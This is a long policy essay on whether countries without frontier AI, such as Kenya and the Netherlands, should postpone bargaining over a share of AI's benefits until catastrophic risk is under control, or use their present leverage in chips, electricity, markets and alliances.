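# Postponing the division of AI's benefits until catastrophic risk is under control, and the loss of bargaining leverage

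## What is being postponed, and the argument against postponing it

Advanced AI could make a few companies and governments very rich and powerful. Many researchers also fear that it could escape human control or cause catastrophic harm. The survival-first view holds that the world should bring the catastrophic risks under control before taking up distributive questions, which concern who receives the wealth, access, resources or power that advanced AI creates. Defenders of the leverage argument object that countries, workers and citizens without advanced AI can bargain over its benefits only before it arrives, so by agreeing to wait they would give up the leverage they need to secure a share.

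On 21 September 2026, Kenya's president, William Ruto, joined 21 other political leaders in endorsing a joint text on AI safety, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to test their models before release and give independent evaluators access. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. They say little about benefits, only that all this should happen "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI" and that every region should have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They don't specify any sum of money, right to use a model, or share of profits.

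The call is not binding, and governments would still have to negotiate the details, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Suppose that, in talks on a treaty, negotiators ask Kenya to police the data centres on its soil, report incidents and stay out of the race for the strongest models. They tell its delegation that sharing AI's benefits will be discussed once the dangerous years are over. A supporter of the survival-first view would advise Kenya to sign, since a fair share of the benefits would be worth nothing to Kenyans after a catastrophe. A defender of the leverage argument would advise it to ask for terms first, because it can get something in return for its signature now and may not be able to later.

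### What there is to share

Kenya could ask for money, access to AI systems, the resources to develop them (computing power, data, trained people), or decision rights (a say in whether and how developers build and release a system). Clare, Manning and Dennis's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* covers the first three. Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* adds "seats at the table" and security guarantees such as military protection.

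Justen also distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing gives others something derived from AI without much changing the balance of power between giver and receiver, while power-sharing does change that balance. His examples of power-sharing are offensive military technology, a veto over key decisions about frontier AI, and a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model without asking permission.

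Access can fall on either side of this line. The United States could let Kenya use a model one to three generations behind the best, through a connection that American staff monitor and can switch off at any time. Kenyan hospitals might benefit greatly, but Kenya would gain no power over the United States. It might even lose some if its hospitals came to depend on a model that the United States could switch off. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) warn in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that "sharing" may amount to dependency. Justen calls his own distinction fuzzy, because a large enough payment that the giver cannot take back also begins to look like power-sharing.

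### Two kinds of postponement

Negotiators can keep distribution off the agenda altogether. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* complains that the social, economic and labour consequences of AI were missing when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026. Nobody needed to argue for leaving them out, because the Council's mandate covers peace and security, and many members said that other UN agencies deal with the rest.

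A proposal's design can also leave out how AI's benefits will be divided. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public buy-in, a demand quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). The wording doesn't require any terms of division, though the public could refuse its buy-in until it had seen some. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), makes the United States and China the initial members of its governing council and anticipates adding other states that have "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". Critics of postponement can cite this clause as clear evidence that states win seats through power or leverage.

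The other kind of postponement is to discuss distribution, and perhaps write a principle into the text, but leave the settlement open. The September call does this with its clause about the gap. The leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies did the same in their New Delhi Declaration, which asked for stronger safeguards and wider access to AI resources together, according to ITWeb's *Balancing the AI revolution* (2026). One respectable reason for leaving the settlement open does not depend on catastrophic risk. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a widely held view that people should not lock in consequential, long-lasting agreements until they know much more about the world after AI's take-off and have reflected on their values.

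Open discussion is the milder of the two kinds of postponement. It gives a country like Kenya a forum, draft texts and allies, which it could quickly turn into a settlement if it saw the balance of power starting to shift. But if the balance shifts before there is a settlement, Kenya's negotiators will have a record of the discussions and nothing to trade. The leverage argument therefore applies to both kinds, but more strongly to silence.

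### Who has frontier AI in late 2026

A frontier state is a country that hosts developers of the most capable AI systems. This is close to the definition in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, the full report that Clare and his co-authors summarise. At present the frontier states are chiefly the United States and China. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an October column in The Indian Express, calls China the only country besides America with genuine frontier capability. According to *Capability club*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, the two countries host around 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity and produced 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, against 13 from everybody else. Neither government signed the September call.

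A middle power has real economic or military weight but no frontier AI of its own. ECFR's examples include Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) uses the term more loosely, describing all the signatories of the September call, including Kenya and Moldova, as arguably middle powers. This looser use hides a difference that the leverage argument depends on. Leicht observes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that poorer countries usually have no strategically vital assets to bargain with. The Netherlands signed the same text as Kenya but has much more to bargain with, because it is home to the company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

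Leicht counts 193 countries without a frontier developer to tax or regulate. Until recently they could at least buy access to the models. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected users, and Leicht reports that the initial list included no firm or government outside the United States. However, Britain's AI Security Institute got access for testing, and was the only non-American government body to do so, according to Gopal and Manjunath in *Can India bell the AI cat?*. An executive order later gave the US government exclusive use of new frontier models for up to 30 days before public release.

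The extreme form of this gap is what theorists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. Several versions of the leverage argument depend on some state eventually gaining one. The argument doesn't require this, because a country may lose its bargaining position long before anyone can dictate to the whole world.

### The leverage argument in five premises

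Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Actors without advanced AI have leverage now.
2. They lose most of it when advanced AI arrives.
3. Without leverage they will not get an acceptable share.
4. Promises made to them early would still hold afterwards.
5. Obtaining those promises early does not cost too much safety.

If all five are true, these actors should seek binding terms now, and a policy of settling distribution later defeats itself.

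Leverage, in premise 1, is the ability to get better terms by withholding something the other side needs or by harming its interests. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a formal study of people bargaining with AI systems, finds the same two sources of leverage. Some countries clearly have something to withhold. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from theft, smuggling and disruption (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026; "SI", for super intelligence, is Washington's current term for AI). The United States would not seek such commitments from countries whose conduct did not affect it. For most other countries, premise 1 is closer to a guess. Wiaterek and Snoeij wrote in 2025 that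 researchers still had to map what bargaining power the poorer majority of states have.

The word "arrives" in Premise 2 is imprecise. Justen defines advanced AI as systems that do many cognitive tasks better and faster than most humans, and there is no single date on which AI reaches that level. Leverage could decline over years, and faster for some parties than for others. Leicht thinks that the makers of essential chips and chip-making equipment can avoid disempowerment for as long as frontier developers depend on them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) refers to acting "before dependencies deepen", which describes the deadline better than a date of arrival does.

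Premise 3 rests on the idea of an outside option, which is what a party gets if no deal is made. The study of human-AI bargaining proves that bargaining guarantees the weaker side only its outside option, which may be worse than what that side started with once the stronger side has changed the world. The same point applies to states. A serious reply, noted by Clare and his co-authors, is that benefits may spread through ordinary markets, as prices for advanced models fall and users in more than 150 countries download open ones. Much then depends on what counts as "acceptable". In Leicht's scenario, countries on the periphery keep growing richer and healthier by today's standards but lose any influence over the leading states. Someone who cares about living standards could accept that outcome, but someone who cares about having a say could not, and would want power-sharing, which markets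 do not provide.

Two published arguments support premises 2 and 3 by a different route, but they are easy to misapply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that a state which values its first gains most would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Rivals can therefore agree to share while neither knows who will win. Forethought gives a numerical example in which the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources and have even odds of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which would bring the winner 10,000 units and leave the loser with 1. Each cares about orders of magnitude, so going from 1 to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Each therefore values the gamble the same as a certain 100 units (the square root of 10,000 times 1), while an even split would give each of them 5,000.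 Once one of them has won, the winner can only lose by sharing, so the deal is no longer available.

That argument relies on uncertainty about who will win, so it works between contenders. Kenya has no chance of winning the race, so it has no gamble to trade away, and its richer partners don't need to insure themselves against a Kenyan win. It has to offer something they need or threaten something they fear. For nearly all of the 193 countries, the argument has to rest on premise 1 instead of the even odds that support it for the two frontier states.

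Premise 4 is hard to reconcile with premise 2, because a more complete shift in power strengthens the case for getting a promise early but weakens the winner's reasons to keep it. Forethought concedes that a power confident of taking most resources by breaking a deal would have a strong motive to break it. Justen warns that a time may come when leading states can abandon nearly all their commitments with few consequences. The argument works only if power shifts far enough that the weak can no longer strike a new bargain, but not so far that courts, treaties or rival powers can no longer enforce an old one. Promises by companies face the same problem. One example is the windfall clause, in which an AI firm commits in advance to give away a set share of any extremely large future profits.

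Premise 5 turns a claim about fairness into advice. A country could be right that it is losing leverage and still be wrong to use it, if bargaining over shares delayed a safety agreement that everybody needed. The draft superintelligence treaty is intended to have few parties because a small group can respond faster. A country's demands also matter, since giving it computing power or capable models in exchange for its signature could spread the dangers that the agreement is meant to contain.

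The argument also applies within countries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that almost every American might agree today that no tiny group should be able to seize complete control of the government, but that as it becomes clearer who stands to gain, those people will work harder to block restrictions that would prevent this. Still, citizens of a frontier state start from a stronger position than Kenya because they can vote and their government can tax the developers.

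### Two readings of "self-defeating"

On one reading, the only harm in postponement is that it prevents a fair division later. The world survives, but by the time the promised talks on sharing AI's benefits begin, the countries that waited have no bargaining leverage left. A supporter of the survival-first view can accept this argument and still prefer to wait, because an unfair future is better than none.

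On the other reading, postponement defeats safety as well, because states that expect to end up with nothing will not cooperate. Justen gives the reasoning for China. If the United States asks China to stop developing its most advanced systems in exchange for money or access, China may fear that the Americans will break the agreement, keep sole control of the technology and leave it with little in return. It could then refuse, or even attack American data centres before the American lead became decisive. This reading shares the survival-first view's aim, but treats an early settlement as part of how the world survives.

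The events of late 2026 only partly support this argument. States have taken steps on safety without agreeing how to divide AI's benefits. More than 30 political leaders had endorsed the September call by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, the US Treasury Secretary said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But these steps required little sacrifice. No state had to give up an AI programme or turn away a profitable data centre, and Justen thinks benefits alone may not be enough to secure sacrifices of that size.

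The safety reading also applies only to states that could wreck a safety agreement by refusing to join it. China could do so, but Kenya probably could not unless developers moved their data centres there to escape the rules. The power to wreck an agreement is itself a form of leverage, so premise 1 is already secure for the states this reading covers. For the other states, only the appeal to fairness remains.

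## The case for securing survival first

Supporters of the survival-first view hold that a worse share for Kenya is a far smaller loss than a catastrophe. This could mean that survival matters more, so the world should give up some fairness when safety and fairness conflict. It could also mean that distribution should come later, so negotiators should leave it alone until the danger has passed. People easily confuse these claims, but the first does not imply the second, since governments can rank defence above museums and still fund both in the same year.

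The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for people who want to maximise total well-being and are neutral about risk (quoted in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*). An existential risk threatens to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely, or to destroy permanently and drastically its potential to develop well. In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, maxipok, that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He reasoned that the future could hold far more people than have lived so far, so even a small reduction in the chance of losing it outweighs almost any improvement in how one generation lives.

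In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord sets out a three-phase strategy for humanity, which *What is existential security* quotes at length. Humanity should first reach existential security, then hold a long reflection on what it ultimately values, and then set about achieving its potential. Existential security means that existential risk is low and stays low, which takes more than getting through an emergency. Ord calculates that at a constant risk of 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, only 5 per cent of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century (1 per cent, 0.9, 0.81 and so on), humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. To achieve that decline, it would need lasting safeguards and major changes to its norms and institutions.

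A country that waited for existential security in Ord's sense could therefore wait for generations. It also isn't clear that his sequence covers a country's share of AI's benefits. The long reflection puts off decisions about humanity's ultimate aims, and a treaty that gave Kenyan hospitals twenty years of access to a model would settle very little about those aims.

Some distributive questions belong in Ord's first phase. He counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction, and one government using AI to rule everybody else badly and for ever would qualify. His strategy therefore requires humanity to prevent the most extreme concentrations of power at the start, but not to settle smaller questions such as whether Kenya gets one or two per cent of the benefits.

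### Extinction forecloses every distribution

The simplest argument for putting survival first is that people must be alive to benefit from AI. It is hard to dispute that survival matters more than how the benefits are divided. If accepting a poor share of them would greatly reduce the risk of extinction, a Kenyan negotiator should accept it.

Even if survival matters more than how AI's benefits are divided, the division doesn't necessarily have to wait until survival is secured. Founders of a company often divide the shares at the start, although bankruptcy would make every share worthless, because agreement gets harder once one of them can run the business alone.

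A gain in safety does not always outweigh a loss in the value of the future. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) give an example in *Against Maxipok*. Governments could form a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but it would lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. If a free future is worth 100, the status quo is worth 99 on average and the world government 95. Following Bostrom's rule would still mean choosing the world government, because the rule is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, regardless of how good that outcome is. The rule works well only if nearly all the futures that avoid catastrophe are about equally good.

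The same arithmetic can test whether early talks on shares are worth the added risk. Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and the talks would reduce it to 89 per cent. They are still worth holding if they make the future after survival more than about 1.1 per cent better (90/89 ≈ 1.011). If they would reduce the chance to 80 per cent, they have to make that future more than 12.5 per cent better. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But the example shows that someone can care enormously about extinction and still favour early talks, provided the talks reduce the chance of survival only slightly.

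Supporters of the survival-first view can fairly reply that everyone shares a loss of safety, whereas much of what one country wins in talks over shares comes out of another country's share. If Kenya gains a billion dollars and the United States gives up a billion, the world gains only because the money does more good in Kenya. Demands that look harmless individually may also add up. If each of the roughly 190 countries without a frontier developer held out for better terms and thereby reduced the world's safety by a hundredth of a percentage point, together they would reduce it by almost two points.

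This argument strongly supports giving survival more weight than fairness, though not infinite weight. It supports postponing distribution only if work on distribution takes scarce resources, such as negotiators' time, away from safety. How much delay results from negotiating the two together is an empirical question.

### People who disagree about justice can agree on survival

Governments do not agree on who deserves the wealth AI creates. One might divide it by population, another by need, and a third might leave it with whoever paid for the data centres. But almost all of them want their people to survive. A supporter of the survival-first view can therefore propose that they sign an agreement on preventing catastrophe now and decide how to divide the wealth fairly later.

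In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) and *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how this works in law. In an incompletely theorized agreement, people agree on a particular result and a modest reason for it without agreeing on any deeper principle. For example, someone who thinks we have obligations to nature and someone who thinks an obscure species might provide a medicine can support the same law protecting endangered species.

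Sunstein also describes the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. They could not base the guidelines on what each crime deserved, because they ranked the crimes differently, or on deterrence, because no evidence linked fine differences in punishment to fewer crimes. So they gave up on theory and started from the average sentences judges had been giving.

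*Bridging the gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) called for researchers worried about AI's present harms to cooperate with those worried about its long-term dangers, even if their reasons differed. Both groups might favour more caution in publishing research that others could misuse, the first because of disinformation and the second because of much more powerful future systems. Similarly, a government that fears terrorists and one that fears human extinction could both support a safety treaty requiring developers to let outsiders test their models before release.

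Such agreements also appeal to the losers. When judges avoid grand theories, Sunstein writes, the losing side loses "a decision, but not the world". Its deepest convictions remain respectable, and it may win another time. A Kenyan government could sign a safety treaty and tell its voters that it had conceded nothing about justice.

That comfort depends on having another chance. People who lose a case in court can bring a different one next year before judges who have no stake in the outcome. If the leverage argument is right, Kenya would have to bring its case later to the governments and companies that had gained most from the delay, and it would have less to offer them. Maas and Stix had in mind researchers who were not giving each other wealth or power by setting an argument aside, so the case Maas and Stix make for doing so doesn't easily apply to states.

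Leaving a question open also affects who gets what. The Sentencing Commission fell back on past practice, which Sunstein admits may have carried ignorance or prejudice into the guidelines. He also warns that incompletely theorized agreements in general may be unjust. If a safety treaty doesn't specify how to divide AI's benefits, they will go by default to whoever owns the models and the chips.

The method works for distribution too, as one of Sunstein's examples shows. People can agree that a worker must prove a disability to receive social security benefits, even if they have no theory of which disabled people deserve what. Governments could likewise agree that clinics in poor countries should get free access to a diagnostic model. One might see this as charity, another as compensation for data, and a third as a way to catch epidemics early.

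They should avoid agreeing only on an abstraction. Sunstein describes laws that require regulation to be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leave others to decide what that means. The clause in the September call about not "widening the gap" is similarly vague. Kenya and the Netherlands can both endorse it, and whoever controls access to the models will decide in practice how wide a gap is acceptable. Maas and Stix saw the same danger in AI policy, where agreement on a vague principle can hide a dispute without producing any action.

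Disagreement about justice is therefore a good reason not to delay safety measures until there is full agreement on how to divide AI's benefits. It does not justify postponing every term about distribution until the risk is under control, so a government can accept that safety should not wait and still ask for free AI access for its clinics this year.

### An AI that nobody can control benefits nobody

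Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend for it. A government may want advanced AI to serve all of humanity, or only its own citizens. Neither is achievable if developers don't know how to make a system pursue any chosen aim. Until they do, arguing over whose aims it should pursue may seem premature.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a stronger version of this idea, common among people who expect superintelligent AI. On this "all or nothing" view, humanity either fails to align AI and permanently loses power, or succeeds and uses AI to solve its other problems. Working on distribution beforehand would then be nearly wasted effort, because no agreement on shares will matter if alignment fails, and a far more capable adviser will be available to help with the division if it succeeds.

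The argument counts strongly against racing. Rivals may cut corners on safety because they believe the winner will own an obedient superintelligence. If the winner can't control it, they end up no better off than the loser. Governments that understood this would have a strong reason to solve alignment together before fighting over who gets to use the superintelligence.

Securing survival first also makes sense as an order for technical work, because engineers cannot build a fair set of aims into a system before they know how to build in any aims at all. But different people would negotiate who chooses those aims. Diplomats could spend a year on voting rules for an international AI body without setting back safety work, unless the talks delayed a safety agreement or used up political attention that alignment researchers needed.

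Solving alignment could weaken other countries' bargaining position. An uncontrolled AI threatens every country, including the one that built it, so that country has a reason to seek the others' cooperation. Once it can reliably direct the AI, it has a powerful tool and needs less help. If the other countries have agreed to wait for proof that AI is aligned before negotiating how to divide its benefits, the talks will begin at about the time the builder can most easily refuse their demands.

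*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* rejects the all-or-nothing view partly for this reason. It lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI. Aligned systems could help with some of the problems that follow, but the paper argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to accelerate research dramatically. An aligned AI could draft an excellent plan for dividing its benefits fairly, but its owner would still have to want such a plan.

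### We know too little to divide the resources well

None of the arguments so far gives a strong reason to postpone all distributive questions. A better reason is that nobody knows how much wealth advanced AI will create or which resources will become scarce. Governments that agreed on a division now might get it badly wrong and then be stuck with it.

Forethought's paper on early agreements calls this worry "deciding before we're ready" and compares it to the laws that stop children from taking on debt or signing long employment contracts, even when they want to, because they may not understand what they are giving up. Adults may be in a similar position with resources that don't exist yet. Someone might sell a claim to future wealth because she can't imagine needing so much, and later learn what she could have done with it. She can't earn it back if AI has taken over most paid work by then.

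Forethought worries about people who would later see that they had reasoned badly, even given what they knew when they signed. They might also have acted on moral views that better reflection would have changed. A homeowner who buys fire insurance and never has a fire is in a different position, because she lost money but reasoned well.

Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s as a warning. The government gave every citizen an equal voucher for a share of the national wealth, but most people knew little about share markets and were living through hyperinflation, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little. According to Forethought, a small group of insiders became extremely wealthy.

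The Russian government distributed privatization vouchers equally, but people could sell them before they understood them and while they badly needed cash. A poor country such as Kenya would face the same danger if it held a tradable claim on future AI profits. In a debt crisis, its finance minister might sell the claim to a foreign fund for a fraction of its eventual worth, leaving the next generation of Kenyans without their share.

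The story is a warning against careless early deals. It doesn't show that Russians would have done better if the state had promised to decide on their shares later, because insiders could have used the delay to strengthen their position. The problem was that people could permanently sell everything, and a contract can limit that.

### Safeguards for early deals

Negotiators can write some terms that don't depend on forecasts. For example, a treaty can promise two per cent of specified profits without anyone having to predict how large they will be. Forethought's paper proposes further safeguards. Many are designed for deals between individuals, but treaty drafters could adapt several of them.

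An early agreement could have a time limit. It might cover only resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, and commit the parties to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. Forethought cites as a precedent the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years. The signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be, and Forethought suggests that the review provision may have made the treaty feasible.

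A cap would limit how much anyone could lose by signing a foolish contract. In Forethought's example, nobody may commit more than 10 per cent of their eventual claim on future resources. The finance minister in the debt crisis could then sell no more than a tenth of Kenya's claim. Forethought also considers capping the fraction that anyone may own, which would have restrained the buyers of Russian vouchers as well as the sellers.

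Drafters could add a guaranteed minimum, which Forethought mentions briefly as a way to limit possible losses. Kenya, for example, might accept a share of unpredictable value if its hospitals were guaranteed continued access to a useful model, whatever the share turned out to be worth. That guarantee may be the most valuable term for a country with few other protections.

Clauses that void unwise deals are harder to design. Courts already release people from some contracts they signed under duress or by mistake, but poor judgement alone is not enough. Forethought suggests that a deal could also lapse if a party had seriously misjudged it on the information available at the time. The parties could even agree to let a future AI model decide whether this had happened. The model would have to distinguish bad decisions from bad luck, and the parties would have to trust it. Kenya, for example,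 might reasonably object to a model built in the country it was suing. A frontier state could also use such a clause to escape a promise it had come to regret.

Forethought's remaining safeguard is a test of understanding that parties must pass before they sign. It suits individuals better than states, because a country that failed would be shut out of the deal even though it might need early terms more than anyone. Forethought concedes that none of the safeguards is foolproof and that they would also block some good deals.

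Ignorance can even help people agree, and it may help the two frontier states while neither knows which of them will lead. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both imagined people choosing the rules of society without knowing their own place in it. Harsanyi argued that such people, if they maximised their expected well-being, would choose the arrangement with the highest total well-being, suitably weighted, while Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off. Forethought suggests that early deals about AI may be a little like this, because people find fair terms more attractive when they are unsure of their own future. Kenya isn't in the race for the most powerful AI, but it can share other risks with richer countries, since none of them knows which of its industries AI will upend.

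Early terms can therefore be provisional, which makes the argument from ignorance much weaker. It is still a good reason to postpone permanent and detailed divisions and to keep countries from selling their claims too early, but it gives little reason to postpone a temporary minimum that the parties can later improve.

But provisional terms create another problem, as Forethought acknowledges. If one party has become much stronger by the renewal date, it can dictate the new terms. The parties may also race to be in the best position by that date, which could unravel the original deal. The shorter the agreement, the less time Kenya is bound by its own mistakes, but the sooner it faces a new negotiation with a stronger partner.

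Drafters can ease this a little by choosing what happens when renewal talks fail. If the agreement lapses, Kenya is left with nothing, but if the old terms continue until both sides agree to change them, Kenya keeps what it already has and the stronger party must offer something better to change them. This assumes the stronger party still obeys the treaty.

The Antarctic Treaty had another protection for states that agreed to wait. Under Article IV, nothing a state did while the treaty was in force could strengthen or weaken a territorial claim, so the signatories could leave ownership unsettled without any of them gaining a legal advantage from the delay. An agreement that stopped the frontier states from building more powerful AI would protect countries without it similarly, because the gap in capability would grow more slowly or not at all. The tests and incident reports in the September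 call would leave developers free to keep building, so Kenya's position would get worse while it waited.

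## What leverage actors without advanced AI have today

How much worse depends on what Kenya has to bargain with at the start. Measuring leverage starts with what each side would get if the talks failed. For example, an AI developer and a chip supplier might together produce something worth 100. Without a deal, the developer could use older chips and get 40, while the supplier could sell to less demanding customers and get 10. Cooperation therefore adds 50. If they split that gain equally, each gets 25 more than it would without a deal, so the developer gets 65 and the supplier 35.

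If AI later replaces most of what the supplier provides, the developer could get 95 alone and the supplier only 2. Cooperation would then add 3, and the supplier would end up with 3.5.

The supplier can negotiate better terms while the developer still needs it. It might do so by finding a second buyer, or by threatening a step that would hurt both sides but hurt the developer more.

| | Developer without a deal | Supplier without a deal | Gain from a deal | Developer gets | Supplier gets |
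|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 | 10 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| Supplier finds a second buyer | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Supplier makes a believable threat | 20 | 5 | 75 | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| AI replaces most of the supply | 95 | 2 | 3 | 96.5 | 3.5 |

The equal split assumes that both sides bargain equally well and can wait equally long. A poor country that needs money this year would probably get less than half of the gain. But the outside options matter more here than the split. Even a supplier that captured the entire gain would get only 5 after AI had replaced most of its work, compared with 60 today.

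The example also keeps the total at 100. If AI raised the total from cooperation to 1,000, and the developer could get 900 alone and the supplier 2 alone, the supplier would get 51. That is more than it gets today, but only about 5 per cent of the total.

### Chip-making machines, chips and materials

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands stopped exporting them, American developers would eventually run short of new chips. But Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, gives several reasons the Dutch government can't easily do this. An ASML division in San Diego builds the light source for every EUV machine, and the US government claims the power to control goods that foreign companies make with American technology. ASML sells almost entirely to Asia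 and the United States, and less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from Europe. EU countries also control their exports individually, so the United States can put pressure on the Netherlands without facing the whole bloc.

The Netherlands restricted ASML's exports to China in 2019 and 2023, both times under American pressure. It had a reason to use its leverage against Washington in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most capable models for users outside the United States. Europeans lost access for nearly three weeks, until Washington lifted the restrictions after negotiating with Anthropic. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, writes that the US government acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and did not seriously consider the effects on its allies.

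Congress, meanwhile, was considering the MATCH Act, which would in effect ban ASML from selling new machines to China, the source of about a fifth of its revenue, and from servicing those already there (Reiners, 2026, *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*). The Dutch government sent a trade delegation to lobby against the bill, which Casteels contrasts with applying pressure of its own. In late November the Dutch trade minister went a little further, telling parliament that if the bill became law, the government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing Reuters). This committed the government only to considering countermeasures, and the dispute was about ASML's sales, not a Dutch share of AI's benefits.

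China has been more willing to use its leverage. Reiners writes that in 2025 it answered American trade measures with export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need, and that European companies suffered too. But China has frontier AI of its own and, unlike the Netherlands, does not rely on the United States for its defence. And if the Netherlands sided with Washington, Beijing could punish it.

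ASML's EUV machines will be hard to replace. According to Mint's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, a Chinese team completed a prototype EUV machine in 2025 and the government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but most experts think China may need a decade. The Netherlands could lose its leverage sooner if ASML moved abroad. Some European officials and executives worry that the Trump administration is pressing ASML to shift more of its business to America.

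The Dutch might do better with a milder threat than a full embargo. RUSI's *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML* notes that ASML is struggling to meet demand even as it expands, so export officials could slow some deliveries without stopping any. South Korea could do the same with memory chips. Countries that don't yet supply anything essential could follow Chatham House's advice to concentrate investment in one or two specialist niches, block foreign takeovers of strategic firms, and trade what they make for long-term access to models.

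### Electricity, customers and capital

Kazakhstan has minerals that AI hardware needs and cheap electricity for data centres. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, and three weeks later became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Associated Press' *As the U.S. and China Form AI Blocs, Countries Are Increasingly Torn* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan also signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving the chip company Nvidia, for a "data center valley". Kazakhstan has in effect found a second buyer, as in the table. But the US State Department says countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while participating substantially in rival initiatives, so Kazakhstan may soon have to choose between the two groups.

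Many countries can offer land and electricity for data centres, so a developer can make them compete before it builds. Once the data centre is built, the host has more leverage because the developer can't move it. But hosting also makes the country a target. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes how Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during Iran's war with the United States.

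Customers have leverage over companies that want their money. India was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025, according to Wiaterek and Snoeij. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, whose article PYMNTS summarises, propose that India, Brazil, South Africa, the EU and others admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies meet safety requirements. These governments could also demand cheaper access for poor countries, but each extra demand would give companies more reason to refuse.

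A threat to stop buying is weak when a developer is already turning customers away. Anthropic limited Mythos to just over 50 organisations because it considered the model too dangerous for general release, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). More foreign demand would not have changed that decision.

Customers can also threaten to switch to Chinese models with published weights. ORF Middle East (2026) considers these models good enough for most business tasks and says they cost a fraction of the price of American ones. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* recommends that middle powers make this threat as a bloc. The threat is fairly believable for routine office work, but less so for cyber defence, where a few months' lag could leave hospitals exposed to attackers with a newer model. Barczentewicz, in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM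 5.2*, put one of the best Chinese models five to six months behind the strongest American models the public had been able to use.

Money is harder to use as leverage because the developers already have so much. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that five American technology companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. A large sovereign wealth fund could still offer a developer billions in exchange for guaranteed access. But it would have to negotiate the deal directly, because buying existing shares on the stock market gives the developer no new money and the fund no special rights.

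### Alliances and nuclear weapons

Allies can offer the United States military bases, intelligence and diplomatic support, which it could not quickly replace. But many of them depend on American protection, so withdrawing their help could hurt them more than it hurt the United States. Leicht expects the United States to respond to a challenge over AI with pressure on trade and security cooperation. The June cut-off also showed that an alliance offers little protection when officials in Washington aren't thinking about allies.

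Governments may find it easier to deal with the companies. On 9 November 2026, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other firms. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings. These governments therefore have enough diplomatic influence to get safety commitments from leading developers, though such commitments are a much smaller sacrifice for developers than giving up profits or control would be.

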